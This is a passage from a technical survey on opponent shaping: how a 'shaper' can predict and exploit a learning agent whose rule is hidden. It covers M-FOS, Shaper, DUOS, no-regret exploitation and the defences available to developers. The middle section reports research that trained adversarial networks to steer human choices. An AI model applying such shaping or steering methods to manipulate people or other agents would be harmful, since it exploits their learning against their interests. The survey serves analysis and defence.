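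Eve tries to predict as well as someone who knows the original key but not Bob's later random draws. Naor and Rothblum point out that no observer can expect to match someone who also knows those draws. A learner that makes fresh private draws therefore keeps its individual moves unpredictable, but the observer still learns the probabilities behind them, which are mostly what a shaper needs.

### Good forecasts can miss what the shaper needs

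The log N bound covers only the play that takes place, so the observer may still not know how the learner would respond to moves nobody has tried.

Suppose a learner divides its opponent's moves into blocks of ten. It defects unless one particular block appears, which makes it cooperate for the next hundred rounds. With two possible moves, there are 1,024 blocks. An observer who knows the rule but not the trigger block can predict almost every move from the start, because the learner nearly always defects. But to get the hundred rounds of cooperation, a shaper has to try about half the blocks on average, which takes some 5,000 rounds. The learner that Zhang and colleagues built to defeat a given shaper has a similar hidden trigger.

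Some tests also change the learner. For example, a learner might cooperate until its counterpart first defects, then defect forever. In a live game, the shaper can discover this only by defecting, which ends the learner's cooperation permanently. A shaper with resettable access can instead test a copy and keep the real learner's cooperation.

### Exploiting an unknown rule from a known family

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, studied a shaper that has a list of candidate rules and wants to profit from whichever one it faces. Every rule on the list is count-based, meaning the learner looks only at how often the shaper played each action in the last m rounds and ignores the order.

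If the learner makes no random choices, the shaper can look for a block of m moves to which at least two of the remaining candidates would respond differently. It can then play the block, watch the response and rule out at least one candidate. For a list of F rules, this takes up to about m × F rounds, or about 10,000 rounds with 1,024 rules and a memory of ten rounds. If every test split the remaining candidates in half, ten tests would be enough, or about 100 rounds. The process is slowest when each rule differs from the others only in some rare situation, as in the example with the secret block.

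A learner that randomizes can give the same response under two different rules, so a single response may not rule anything out. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore have the shaper compare its own payoffs instead of trying to identify the rule. For each candidate rule, the shaper works out the best sequence of 2m moves against it. The first m moves fill the learner's memory with the right counts, and the second m moves collect the payoff. The shaper then tries these sequences and records what each one earns in its second half. Choosing among them is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and good algorithms already exist for finding the best machine while losing little on the others.

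Over T rounds, a shaper using this method earns at least half of what it could have earned if it knew the true rule and planned perfectly, minus a loss on the order of √(F × m × T). If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then with 100 candidate rules (F), a memory of five rounds (m) and a million rounds of play (T), the loss is about 0.02 a round, ignoring constants. With 1,024 rules and a memory of ten rounds, it is about 0.1 a round.

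The guarantee also requires what Ahmadi and colleagues call a "blank" action, which gives both players zero whatever the other does. Playing it m times clears the learner's memory, so the shaper can return the learner to its starting behaviour at any time. Few real interactions offer such an action, although a shaper that can open a new account gets much the same effect. The guarantee doesn't cover a learner that has a long memory or that changes permanently after certain events.

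Half the best possible payoff can also be less than the shaper would get from one good fixed strategy, which requires no list of rules. Ahmadi and colleagues measured the "deception bonus", the extra payoff a shaper gets from the best sequence of moves against a known learning rule, compared with the best fixed mixed strategy. Their learner used fictitious play, always choosing the best reply to the shaper's record of past moves, and they drew 500 random games for each setting.

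In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average bonus was large and grew with the number of actions. It stayed low in games where the two players' payoffs were independent. Discovering the exact rule may therefore matter most when the players' interests are opposed. But these games were small, with 25 rounds in one set of tests and three actions in the other, and the learning rule was the same in all of them.

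An opponent that knows the rule completely may still be unable to exploit it fully. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence of actions against this same learner, or even approximating it, is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, so probably no method is fast in every game. In one of their constructions, the shaper has only five actions but needs 12,901 rounds of preparation before the learner first makes the reply that benefits the shaper. These are worst cases, and Ahmadi and colleagues also give exact methods for finding the best sequence when there are few actions or the learner's memory is short.

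### Recovering a rule from five observations

A shaper can narrow its list of candidate rules by assuming that the learner behaves sensibly. Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023), in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, used such assumptions to recover learning rules with a method called side-information assisted regression (SIAR). The analyst knows the payoffs and sees only five points from a short stretch of a single game, each giving the players' mixed strategies and how fast they are changing.

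SIAR fits a polynomial formula that gives the rate of change for any combination of strategies. Many polynomials fit five points, so the analyst adds constraints. For example, probabilities must never become negative and must add up to 1, and each player's changes must, on the whole, favour actions that currently give it a higher payoff. To make a constraint hold everywhere and not just at the five points, the method builds the relevant polynomials out of squares, which cannot be negative.

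Sakos and colleagues first tested SIAR on matching pennies. Both players followed the replicator rule, under which an action gains probability when its payoff is above the player's current average. The task was to predict play up to time 10 from the five points, which covered the first 0.8 units of time. SINDy, a general method for discovering equations from data, was accurate only near the five points, while SIAR's predictions were nearly perfect throughout. When Sakos and colleagues added noise to the points, SIAR needed both constraints to predict this accurately.

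SIAR was also tested on congestion games, in which players choose between two options and do worse when more of the others choose the same one. With ten players, these games have 252 possible equilibria. Using five points from a quarter of a unit of time, SIAR scored an average of at least 96.1% at predicting where the players would settle, over 100 random runs for each rule.

The constraints are properties that a developer normally wants in a learner. A rule that often moved towards lower-reward actions would be harder to recover, but it would also learn poorly. So even if the developer keeps the rule secret, opponents have some information about it if they know that the agent learns well.

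A shaper in a live game has much less information than the analyst in these tests, because it sees individual moves rather than probabilities. Estimating one probability to within about 0.05 takes around 100 moves, and the learner may have changed by then. SIAR also assumes that each player's rate of change depends only on the current strategies, which isn't true of a learner with a private memory of earlier rounds or momentum in its updates.

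### Which payoffs can play reveal?

A learner's payoffs can be hidden in the same way as its step size. Suppose Left gives one learner a payoff of 1 when the shaper plays Up and 0 when it plays Down, but always gives a second learner 0.5. Right gives both learners the same payoff. If the shaper plays Up half the time, Left's average payoff is 0.5 for both learners, and they behave identically. If the shaper switches to playing Up 90% of the time, Left's average payoff rises to 0.9 for the first learner but stays at 0.5 for the second.

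Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) proved a general version of this in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. In their model, a leader announces a strategy and a follower tends to choose the reply that gives it the highest reward, with some randomness. In some games, a leader that only observes replies to a single strategy can't be sure of finding a good one, even with unlimited data. The leader does better by choosing strategies that make the replies informative. With their algorithm, the leader's shortfall from the best possible strategy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observations, so four times as many observations cut the shortfall in half. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. Their follower already knows how to reply to each announced strategy, so a shaper facing a follower that is still learning would have to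 wait for it to adjust before each observation was useful.

The size of the changes matters as well as their number. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) studied what an analyst can infer about a firm's profits from its decisions to enter markets. In the smallest case, with two market conditions and two actions per firm, the analyst must see the firm respond to at least three different policies of its rival. The analyst also needs data from two settings in which the firms' actions affect future market conditions differently.

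The three rival policies could in principle be as close together as entering with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, but the analyst would then learn almost nothing in practice. Liu and Lin caution that identifying an effect is not the same as measuring it. If the rival's policies vary ten times less, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data to measure how one rival's action affects the firm's profit, and about 10,000 times as much to measure effects that depend on two rivals acting together.

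In an example from US airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters in which both it and American appeared, so the data contained little evidence of how American behaved when Southwest was inactive. Even for the best-measured effect that depended on the rival, the range of uncertainty was about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to the same width would take about 35 times as much information.

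When a shaper plays against a learner, this variation comes from the shaper's own moves, so a shaper that settles early on one profitable strategy learns little more about the learner.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

The learners discussed so far do not try to predict the shaper. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) asked what happens when both players try to predict each other and both maximise exactly. In their example, two people play matching pennies once a day for small prizes, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

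If A were certain to play Heads and B predicted this, B would play whatever beats Heads. A would predict that and switch to Tails. So if both players predict well, at least one of them must randomize. But a player who maximises exactly will randomize only if both actions are worth the same. In Foster and Young's illustration, B believes that A will play Heads with probability 0.127. B's two actions are then equally good only if the values B places on the four prizes satisfy one exact equation. If people's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability of this is zero, so at least one player must be predicting badly.

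Foster and Young prove that, in two-player games that are close to zero-sum and in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomize over all their actions, at least one player's forecast errors never converge to zero, with probability one. This holds for players who plan ahead, whatever learning rules they use and whatever they believed at the start.

This is consistent with the log N bound, which assumes that the observer starts with a list containing the true rule. As Foster and Young explain, Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each assigns a positive probability to the strategy the other is using. When tastes come from a continuous range, the observer would need an infinite list. Nachbar gave another reason why the condition often fails. If each player believes that the other has some fixed probability of playing Heads, each will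 usually choose Heads or Tails with certainty, and neither will be behaving as the other expects.

A developer could not easily turn this theorem into a defence. The learner, like the shaper, would have to predict and maximise, and the theorem does not establish which of the two fails to predict. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still see regularities in the players' average behaviour. These may be all a shaper needs. In matching pennies, for example, if both players use fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium.

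### Secrets that take too long to compute

A learner can also be predictable in principle but far too hard to predict in practice. Suppose a secret 128-bit key determines all of a learner's apparently random choices. By the log N bound, an observer with unlimited computing power would make forecast errors of 0.1 or more in at most about 4,400 rounds on average. But the direct method would require checking all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

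Whether a faster method exists depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is thought to be an example, because recovering the primes from the product seems to take very long. Naor and Rothblum show that if one-way functions exist, an efficient program can behave in ways that no efficient observer can learn to predict. If they do not exist, an efficient observer who knows everything about the program except its secret can learn to predict any efficient program of the kind they study. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) showed that, without one-way functions, an observer could succeed even with no prior knowledge of the program. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and much of modern encryption depends on them.

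A developer can hide a learner's individual random draws behind a short secret key, much as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, but a shaper can still plan against the learner's average response. The hardness result shows only that some programs are unlearnable if one-way functions exist. An ordinary learning rule with a few numerical settings and no key may still be easy to predict.

### Known rules with unpredictable paths

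Play can be hard to forecast even when the learning rule is fully public. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) covers a broad family of learning rules in games with two players and two actions each. In games like matching pennies, where each player's best reply leads the other to switch, the strategies of learners that adapt quickly often cycle or become chaotic instead of settling down.

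In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every ten rounds. If an observer knows the learner's current strategy to within 0.001, its forecast will be off by about 0.1 after 66 rounds. Measuring the strategy ten times more precisely delays that error by only 33 rounds. Knowing the rule does not prevent the error, because it comes from imprecision in measuring the starting strategy.

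The rule can be easy to recover even when play is chaotic. Sakos and colleagues also tested a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors, in which ties slightly favour one player, and report near-perfect recovery there too.

Chaos therefore protects a learner against long-range forecasts more than against shaping, because a shaper sees new moves every round and can keep correcting its estimate of the learner's strategy. Pangallo and colleagues add that the paths they found in these small games were almost cyclical, so a player might guess the pattern and exploit it, although working it out could take a lot of effort. In the games they studied, the instability also comes from two learners reacting to each other. A shaper can stop reacting by keeping to one mixed strategy, and a no-regret learner then settles on its best reply to that strategy.

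### Experiments with people and animals

Human learning rules are hidden, so experiments on human choices offer some evidence of how much an observer can recover from behaviour alone. Psychologists traditionally assume a family of rules, such as the one with a step size and a sensitivity, and estimate its parameters for each person. More recent studies use recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one choice to the next and can learn to predict choices without an explicit formula for how the person learns.

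In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained a network of this kind on people's choices in a two-armed bandit task, where they repeatedly choose between two options that sometimes give a reward. The participants were 34 people with unipolar depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy volunteers. The network learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, and so to imitate how people adapt to rewards.

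Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used such models to steer people. They trained a network on people's choices in a task, then trained an adversary to push choices towards a target pattern. The adversary succeeded in all three experiments, one on choosing between options, one on holding back a response and one on making a social decision. According to the paper's supplement, the software in the choice task fetched the reward information from a separate system before every choice, so the adversary could adjust the rewards as the person played.

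Dezfouli and colleagues did not need to identify a formula for human learning, because their adversary could practise on a model that imitated people well enough. A shaper could do much the same to a software agent with a hidden learning rule, using recorded play from other copies of the agent to build the model. However, the participants were not trying to hide how they learned, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work against someone who was.

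Neural networks can also produce a readable account of an individual's rule. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small networks, often with only one to four units, to eight datasets from animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. The networks predicted individual behaviour better than the classical models. They were also small enough that the researchers could plot how each network's internal state changed after each action and reward. The plots showed features missing from the usual formulas, such as step sizes that depended on the subject's current state.

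Fitting a network to one person's choices normally takes more data than that person provides. Ji-An and colleagues also used data from other participants, so a few hundred choices from each person were enough. A shaper could do the same with agents from one vendor: it would learn what they have in common from all of them, and then need only a short record of the one it wants to steer.

Changing the rule's parameters during play may not prevent this kind of inference either. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters underlying human choice behavior* (2024) describes a network trained only on simulated learners doing a two-armed bandit task. The researchers then fixed its weights and used it to estimate, choice by choice, how real people's learning parameters were changing. A shaper that knows the family of rules could train such a network on its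 own simulations before meeting the learner.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives some evidence for the case where the shaper does not know the family of learning rules. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (2022) used such networks to predict people's moves in that game and did significantly better than the best earlier methods. The same researchers had previously tried to predict human decisions with standard reinforcement learning models and failed. An observer that learns directly from examples of play can thus make useful forecasts even where one that assumes the wrong family fails.

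## Can an opponent shape an agent without knowing its learning rule?

A shaper that can practise on copies of a learner does not have to work out its learning rule. It can try many ways of playing and keep those that score best once the learner has adapted. Lu and colleagues built such a shaper, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), in 2022. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it scored far higher than LOLA, even though LOLA had an exact model of the learner.

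### Learning to shape by trial and error

M-FOS treats the learner's whole period of adaptation as one long game. A full episode of the original game, such as a run of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, counts as a single move in this larger game. Training repeats these steps:

1. The shaper and a fresh learner start with random policies.
2. They play one episode.
3. The learner updates its policy by its own rule.
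4. A neural network takes in whatever the shaper can observe and chooses the shaper's policy for the next episode.
5. After a fixed number of episodes (100 in the simpler games), an optimiser adjusts the network to raise the shaper's total return, and training starts again with a fresh learner.

The learning rule operates only in step 3, and the shaper, unlike LOLA, never has to differentiate it. Lu and colleagues used two general-purpose optimisers. One, PPO (proximal policy optimization), is a standard reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely if they led to better returns than expected. The other, a genetic algorithm, tries random variations of a network and builds on the best one.

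The earlier example shows why total returns are enough. The learner's probability of cooperating, q, again starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.02 with each episode of tit-for-tat and falls by 0.02 with each episode of defection. Suppose the shaper tries three plans, each for 100 episodes.

| Shaper's plan | Shaper's average per round | Learner's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | −1.87 | −2.07 |
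| Always play tit-for-tat | −1.07 | −1.07 |
| Play tit-for-tat until q reaches 1, then alternate episodes of defection and tit-for-tat | −0.69 | −1.83 |

Under the third plan, each episode of defection lowers q only from 1 to 0.98, and the next episode of tit-for-tat restores it. Once the alternation begins, the shaper averages −0.51 and the learner −2.01, which is slightly worse than the learner could guarantee itself by always defecting. The shaper can choose this plan by comparing three totals, without knowing that the learner follows a gradient.

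### What M-FOS earned

In the full game, M-FOS arrived at a similar plan against a naive learner. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection. It averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, whereas LOLA earned −1.30 against the same kind of learner. (The real learner adjusts five probabilities and not one, so the close match with the small case is a coincidence.)

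This kind of switching exploits the learner's small steps, so Lu and colleagues also tested a learner that could see the shaper's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps towards its best reply before playing. Switching no longer worked against this learner, but M-FOS still earned −0.71 with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion, the same amount as the shaper in the earlier example of extortion with a factor of three.

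M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Two M-FOS agents trained together cooperated almost fully, earning −1.01 each. Lu and colleagues got this result by first training each agent against naive learners, then gradually replacing those learners with the other M-FOS agent.

M-FOS's win over LOLA depended on the choice of optimiser. The main results report the better of two, PPO and a genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS only drew level with LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02, and only the genetic algorithm found the exploit. Against the naive learner, PPO did better, scoring −0.51 to the genetic algorithm's −0.745. A learner may therefore have a weakness that a shaper fails to find by practising against it, but a developer who tests an agent with a single optimiser could miss the weakness too.

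LOLA also beat M-FOS in Chicken, where LOLA tended to drive straight at its opponent after its first update. M-FOS began with a random policy and averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening policy, M-FOS won 0.5 to −1.5.

### What M-FOS could see

M-FOS did not need the learning rule, but in the prisoner's dilemma and the other matrix games it observed the learner's exact policy after every episode. The learners in those tests updated only from the two players' current policies, so M-FOS had every input to the next update. In most real interactions, a shaper would see only the learner's moves.

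Lu and colleagues limited M-FOS to observing behaviour in only one game, the Coin Game, where the learner was a neural network trained with PPO. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62. When agents of the same kind played each other, two PPO learners scored 4.25 each and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each.

However, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) found that the Coin Game is a weak test of shaping. A well-trained agent could collect all the coins before an untrained opponent reached them, so the opponent learned little. A shaper without memory did about as well as one with memory, because the positions of players and coins often reveal who has just taken which coin. Some of M-FOS's advantage in this game may therefore have come from skill at collecting coins.

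*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, from a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The standard M-FOS, which has access to the learner's policy, scored 3.88 a round against a naive learner's 1.08. A version given only the 20 rounds of the previous match scored 3.13 to the learner's 1.83.

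Hiding the learner's current policy thus removed most of what the shaper had been earning above the mutual-cooperation payoff, but the learner still earned far less than 3. The restricted shaper also lost its memory after every match, so a better-designed one might have done more with the same moves.

### A shaper that remembers how the learner has changed

Khan and colleagues first released Shaper, a simplification of M-FOS, in 2023. The agent is a single recurrent network whose memory lasts through a whole trial, which consists of all the episodes against one learner. It can therefore use both the moves made so far in the current episode ("history") and the way the learner has changed between episodes ("context"). M-FOS needs two networks for this and carries over only the most recent episode.

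In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with long but finite episodes, the Shaper agent scored −0.1 a round, while the naive learner it played against scored −2.8. M-FOS scored −0.6 to the learner's −2.3. In matching pennies, a learner can protect itself against any fixed policy by tossing a coin. A shaper without memory scored zero in this game, but the Shaper agent scored 0.9 a round.

Khan and colleagues then tested what happens if the learner suddenly stops learning. They froze its policy after two episodes, which had not happened in the shaper's training. Rewarding a frozen learner for cooperating cannot change its behaviour, so the shaper should play the best reply to the fixed policy. The Shaper agent switched to defection, whether the learner had frozen as a cooperator or as a defector. It earned −0.8 and the learner earned −2.0. A shaper without context failed to adjust and earned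 −1.25, while the learner earned −1.75.

Switching off learning without warning didn't protect the learner, because the shaper could see from its play that it had stopped responding. To test how much play the shaper needs to see, Khan and colleagues wiped the shaper's memory between episodes of matching pennies. With two rounds per episode, the shaper won nothing, compared with 0.5 a round when its memory was intact. With 100 rounds per episode, it won 0.5 a round whether or not its memory was wiped, because a long episode is enough to reveal the learner's current policy.

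The same training can also benefit the learner. In a larger grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens that determine how they act when they meet. The Shaper agent picked up most of the defect tokens early on, which left the learner to discover that cooperating was beneficial. Shaper scored 22.44 per episode and the learner 21.49, while two naive learners scored 5.56 each.

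Shaping gets harder as the number of players grows. Souly and colleagues found that a Shaper agent exploited its co-players in every three-player game they tried, but had mixed success with four or five players. It did worst in games where cooperation benefits players only if a majority cooperates.

### How much practice does shaping take?

When Lee and colleagues reproduced these methods, they trained each one on millions of learners. For M-FOS in the matrix games, they ran 1,024 updates with 4,096 fresh learners each, or about 4.2 million learners. Each learner adapted over 100 episodes, for a total of about 420 million episodes. For Shaper, they ran 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidate networks and tested each candidate on 10 learners, or 10 million learners in total. Each learner played 1,000 rounds, for a total of 10 billion rounds.

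Practice on this scale is cheap in simulation but would be expensive, and possibly slow, against a live service. If each episode took one second, 420 million episodes would take more than 13 years in sequence, or about five days with a thousand accounts playing in parallel. At one cent per episode, they would cost $4.2 million.

Training can take far fewer restarts if each learner plays many games at once. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS with 1,000 updates, each based on a learner that played 512 games in parallel. This required roughly 1,000 fresh learners, but they still played about eight million episodes in total. None of these figures is a minimum, since researchers who simulate their own learners have little reason to keep the numbers low.

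The only theoretical analysis among these works is by Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*. They studied a simplified M-FOS that divides all possible policies into a grid and keeps a table of the value of each choice. They proved that a certain amount of practice is enough to come close to the best shaping policy, apart from an error that depends on how coarse the grid is. For a shaper that watches behaviour, this amount grows in proportion to

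(number of state–action pairs)^(2 × number of players × length of the record)

where the record is the past play that the shaper takes into account. In single-round matching pennies there are two state–action pairs and two players, so the amount grows as 16 to the power of the record's length. Each extra round of record multiplies it by 16. Going from two rounds to four multiplies it by 256, and going from two to ten multiplies it by more than four billion. Fung and colleagues report that their experiments with records of two, three and four rounds agreed with this scaling. The version that reads the learner's parameters needed a table too large for their computer's memory, even in this tiny game.

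A developer can't rely on this result for protection, because it is an upper bound. It gives an amount of practice that is enough for one method, and shaping may be possible with less. Neural networks avoid the table by treating similar situations alike, which is how M-FOS handled the Coin Game. Still, the exponential growth suggests that an opponent will need more practice against a learner whose behaviour depends on a long and varied past.

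### Meeting a learner it has not practised on

A shaper that cannot practise on the real learner can practise on a substitute. The value of secrecy then depends on how well the shaper's skill carries over, and Lee and colleagues' tournament offers some evidence. They trained M-FOS only on naive learners, then matched it with several other methods:

- LOLA, in a version that estimates the other player's policy from its moves
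- POLA, a refinement of LOLA, also with an estimated policy
- Reciprocator, which rewards or punishes the other player for how it affects Reciprocator's own returns
- DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method

| M-FOS plays against | M-FOS's average per round | Other player's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| POLA | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| Reciprocator | 2.61 | 1.55 |
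| DUOS | 2.00 | 1.73 |

M-FOS outscored every opponent in the table, but it exceeded the mutual-cooperation payoff only against the kind of learner it had trained against. LOLA allows a direct comparison because Lu and colleagues had also trained M-FOS against it. M-FOS scored above the mutual-cooperation payoff with that training, but only a little over half of that payoff without it. The comparison is rough because the payoffs and the version of LOLA differed between the two experiments, but it suggests that training against the opponent's learning rule makes a large difference.

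An unfamiliar learning rule therefore seems to reduce a shaper's profit a good deal but help the learner only a little. The other players in the table earned between 1.36 and 1.73, compared with the naive learner's 1.08, and all earned less than the 3 they would have got from mutual cooperation. Most of them are shapers themselves, so the table does not isolate the effect of an ordinary learner hiding its rule.

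A mismatch can also hurt both sides badly. In Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, a crash pays each player 0 and swerving together pays 3. M-FOS and Shaper both trained against naive learners that give way, and each earned about 3.9 a round against one. When they played each other, neither gave way and they earned 0.06 and 0.26. Results were more varied in Khan and colleagues' grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. Their Shaper agent scored 7.32 against M-FOS but 28.61 against the shaper without memory, more than it earned against the naive learners it had trained on.

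A different step size offers much less protection than a different kind of rule. After each match, DUOS uses a small neural network to update the shaper's policy. The network's only inputs are the shaper's own payoffs and policy and the record of play. Lee and colleagues trained it on naive learners with step sizes between 1 and 10, then tested it on one with a step size of 25. DUOS earned 3.96 a round and the learner 0.90. Towards the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%.

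Lee and colleagues also replayed these games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. DUOS had learned a way of steering gradient learners that still worked for step sizes outside its training range.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS played against two ordinary learning rules. It had practised on PPO learners and earned 0.411 a step against one, while the PPO learner lost 0.447. The other opponent, DUOS, did not learn to shape in this game and ended up behaving like REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method. Against DUOS, M-FOS earned only 0.097 a step and DUOS lost only 0.119. The unfamiliar rule may have caused some of this difference. But DUOS was also the stronger player, beating the PPO learner by 0.230 to −0.216, so we can't tell how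 much protection came from the change of rule.

### Hiding the code or limiting practice

If an agent uses a common learning rule, keeping its code secret gives it almost no protection against this kind of shaper. The shaper can write its own gradient learners and practise on millions of them before meeting the real agent. An unusual rule is harder to imitate, but a shaper can still practise on the agent itself through new accounts, or on a model trained on the agent's recorded play.

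A developer who wants to protect a learner should therefore worry more about opponents repeatedly starting over against a fresh copy of it than about them seeing its code. Charging for each interaction, limiting how many accounts one customer can open and slowing down new accounts would all make this kind of practice harder. The developer could also let the agent keep one memory across all its counterparts, so that a new account no longer comes with a fresh learner. The serious drawback is that a successful shaper would then also change how the agent treats everyone else.

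Limiting a shaper's practice against an agent is most useful if the agent's learning rule is also hard to guess. A shaper can practise on other learners if the rule is well known, and if it can open unlimited accounts, it can practise on the agent itself even when the rule is unusual. No experiment described here has tested how well the two defences work together. To test this, researchers would have to train shapers on plausible substitutes, give them a limited number of attempts at the real learner, and record how much they gained.

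Some more recent work extends shaping by practice, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies it to language models. Other methods replace practice with a general assumption about how players learn. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the other player's policy follows from its action-values, the returns it can expect from each action. A LOQA agent estimates those values and how its own play would change them, and it ends up playing much like tit-for-tat.

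Duque and colleagues introduced a related method in 2025, Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the player's average in that situation. For two players, the method replaces the shaper's advantage with

own advantage now + β × γ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now)

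where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. If the interaction has gone well for the shaper so far, the extra term favours actions that benefit the other player. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that harm the other player. The method can handle more than two players, continuous actions and partial observation.

LOQA and Advantage Alignment could in principle shape a learner without access to its code or fresh copies to practise on, as long as the learner tends to move towards actions that bring it more reward. But both methods need an estimate of the other player's values, so a learner that hid its payoffs would be harder for them to shape. They are also hard to reproduce. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues got LOQA to work in one of three runs with the published settings and in none of three with the released code. They had no released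 code for Advantage Alignment in that game, and it failed in all six of their attempts.

Lee and colleagues also tried to make a learner harder to exploit without hiding anything. They repeatedly trained new opponents, which could see DUOS's current policy, to exploit it, and then trained DUOS against them. In matching pennies, this cut the amount a newly trained exploiter could win from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made no clear difference to DUOS's tournament score.

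## Are learners that randomize their moves safe from exploitation?

Randomizing protects a learner in games of pure conflict, but in other games a shaper can often exploit the learner without predicting any of its moves. The standard no-regret algorithms all randomize, and Deng and colleagues found a game in which one fixed sequence of moves exploits a whole class of these algorithms.

### Why no-regret algorithms randomize

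*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* proves that a learner must randomize to be no-regret against every opponent. If an adversary can always predict the learner's next action, it can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. Fictitious play, which makes no random choices, fails in this way.

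Three standard algorithms avoid the problem. Each keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far, and each adds randomness when it turns the totals into a move:

- Multiplicative weights plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total), where η is the step size.
- EXP3 does much the same for a learner that sees only the payoff of the action it chose. It divides that payoff by the probability of having chosen the action, which makes its estimated totals correct on average.
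- Follow the perturbed leader gives each action a random head start and then plays the action with the highest total.

These algorithms are closely related. With head starts drawn from one particular distribution, follow the perturbed leader is equivalent to multiplicative weights.

If the learner can see what every action would have earned, its total for each action depends only on the shaper's moves, not on its own random draws. A shaper that knows the learner's payoffs can therefore calculate these totals exactly, even though it cannot predict the learner's next move.

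### What makes a learner mean-based

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) introduced the term "mean-based" for algorithms that rarely play an action whose total has fallen well behind. In a game of T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it meets this condition in every round, for every pair of actions i and j:

if total of i < total of j − γT, then the probability of playing i is at most γ

The number γ sets both how far behind an action must fall and how rarely the learner may then play it. A learner is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The usual versions of all three algorithms above are mean-based.

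For example, suppose a learner uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01 in a game of 10,000 rounds. If one action is 500 points behind another, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The smallest γ for which this learner meets the condition is about 0.034.

A learner with less information can't be as decisive. Durmann and Kleber (2026) proved in *Mean-Based Algorithms* that if a learner sees only its own payoffs and doesn't know how long the game will last, γ cannot shrink faster than roughly 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds played.

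### Top for half the game, then Bottom

In the game that Deng and colleagues constructed, the shaper chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The learner's payoff for Left against Top is √γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.0001. Each cell gives the shaper's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

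The shaper earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the shaper loses 2 points a round. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, it cannot average more than 0 against any reply. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and the shaper plays Top for the first 5,000 and Bottom for the rest. Because γT is 1, the learner almost never plays an action that is more than one point behind.

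| Rounds played | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.01 | −101 | 0 | Left |
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | Left or Right |
| 5,052 | −2 | −4,948 | 0 | Right |
| 9,998 | −4,948 | −2 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | The game is over |

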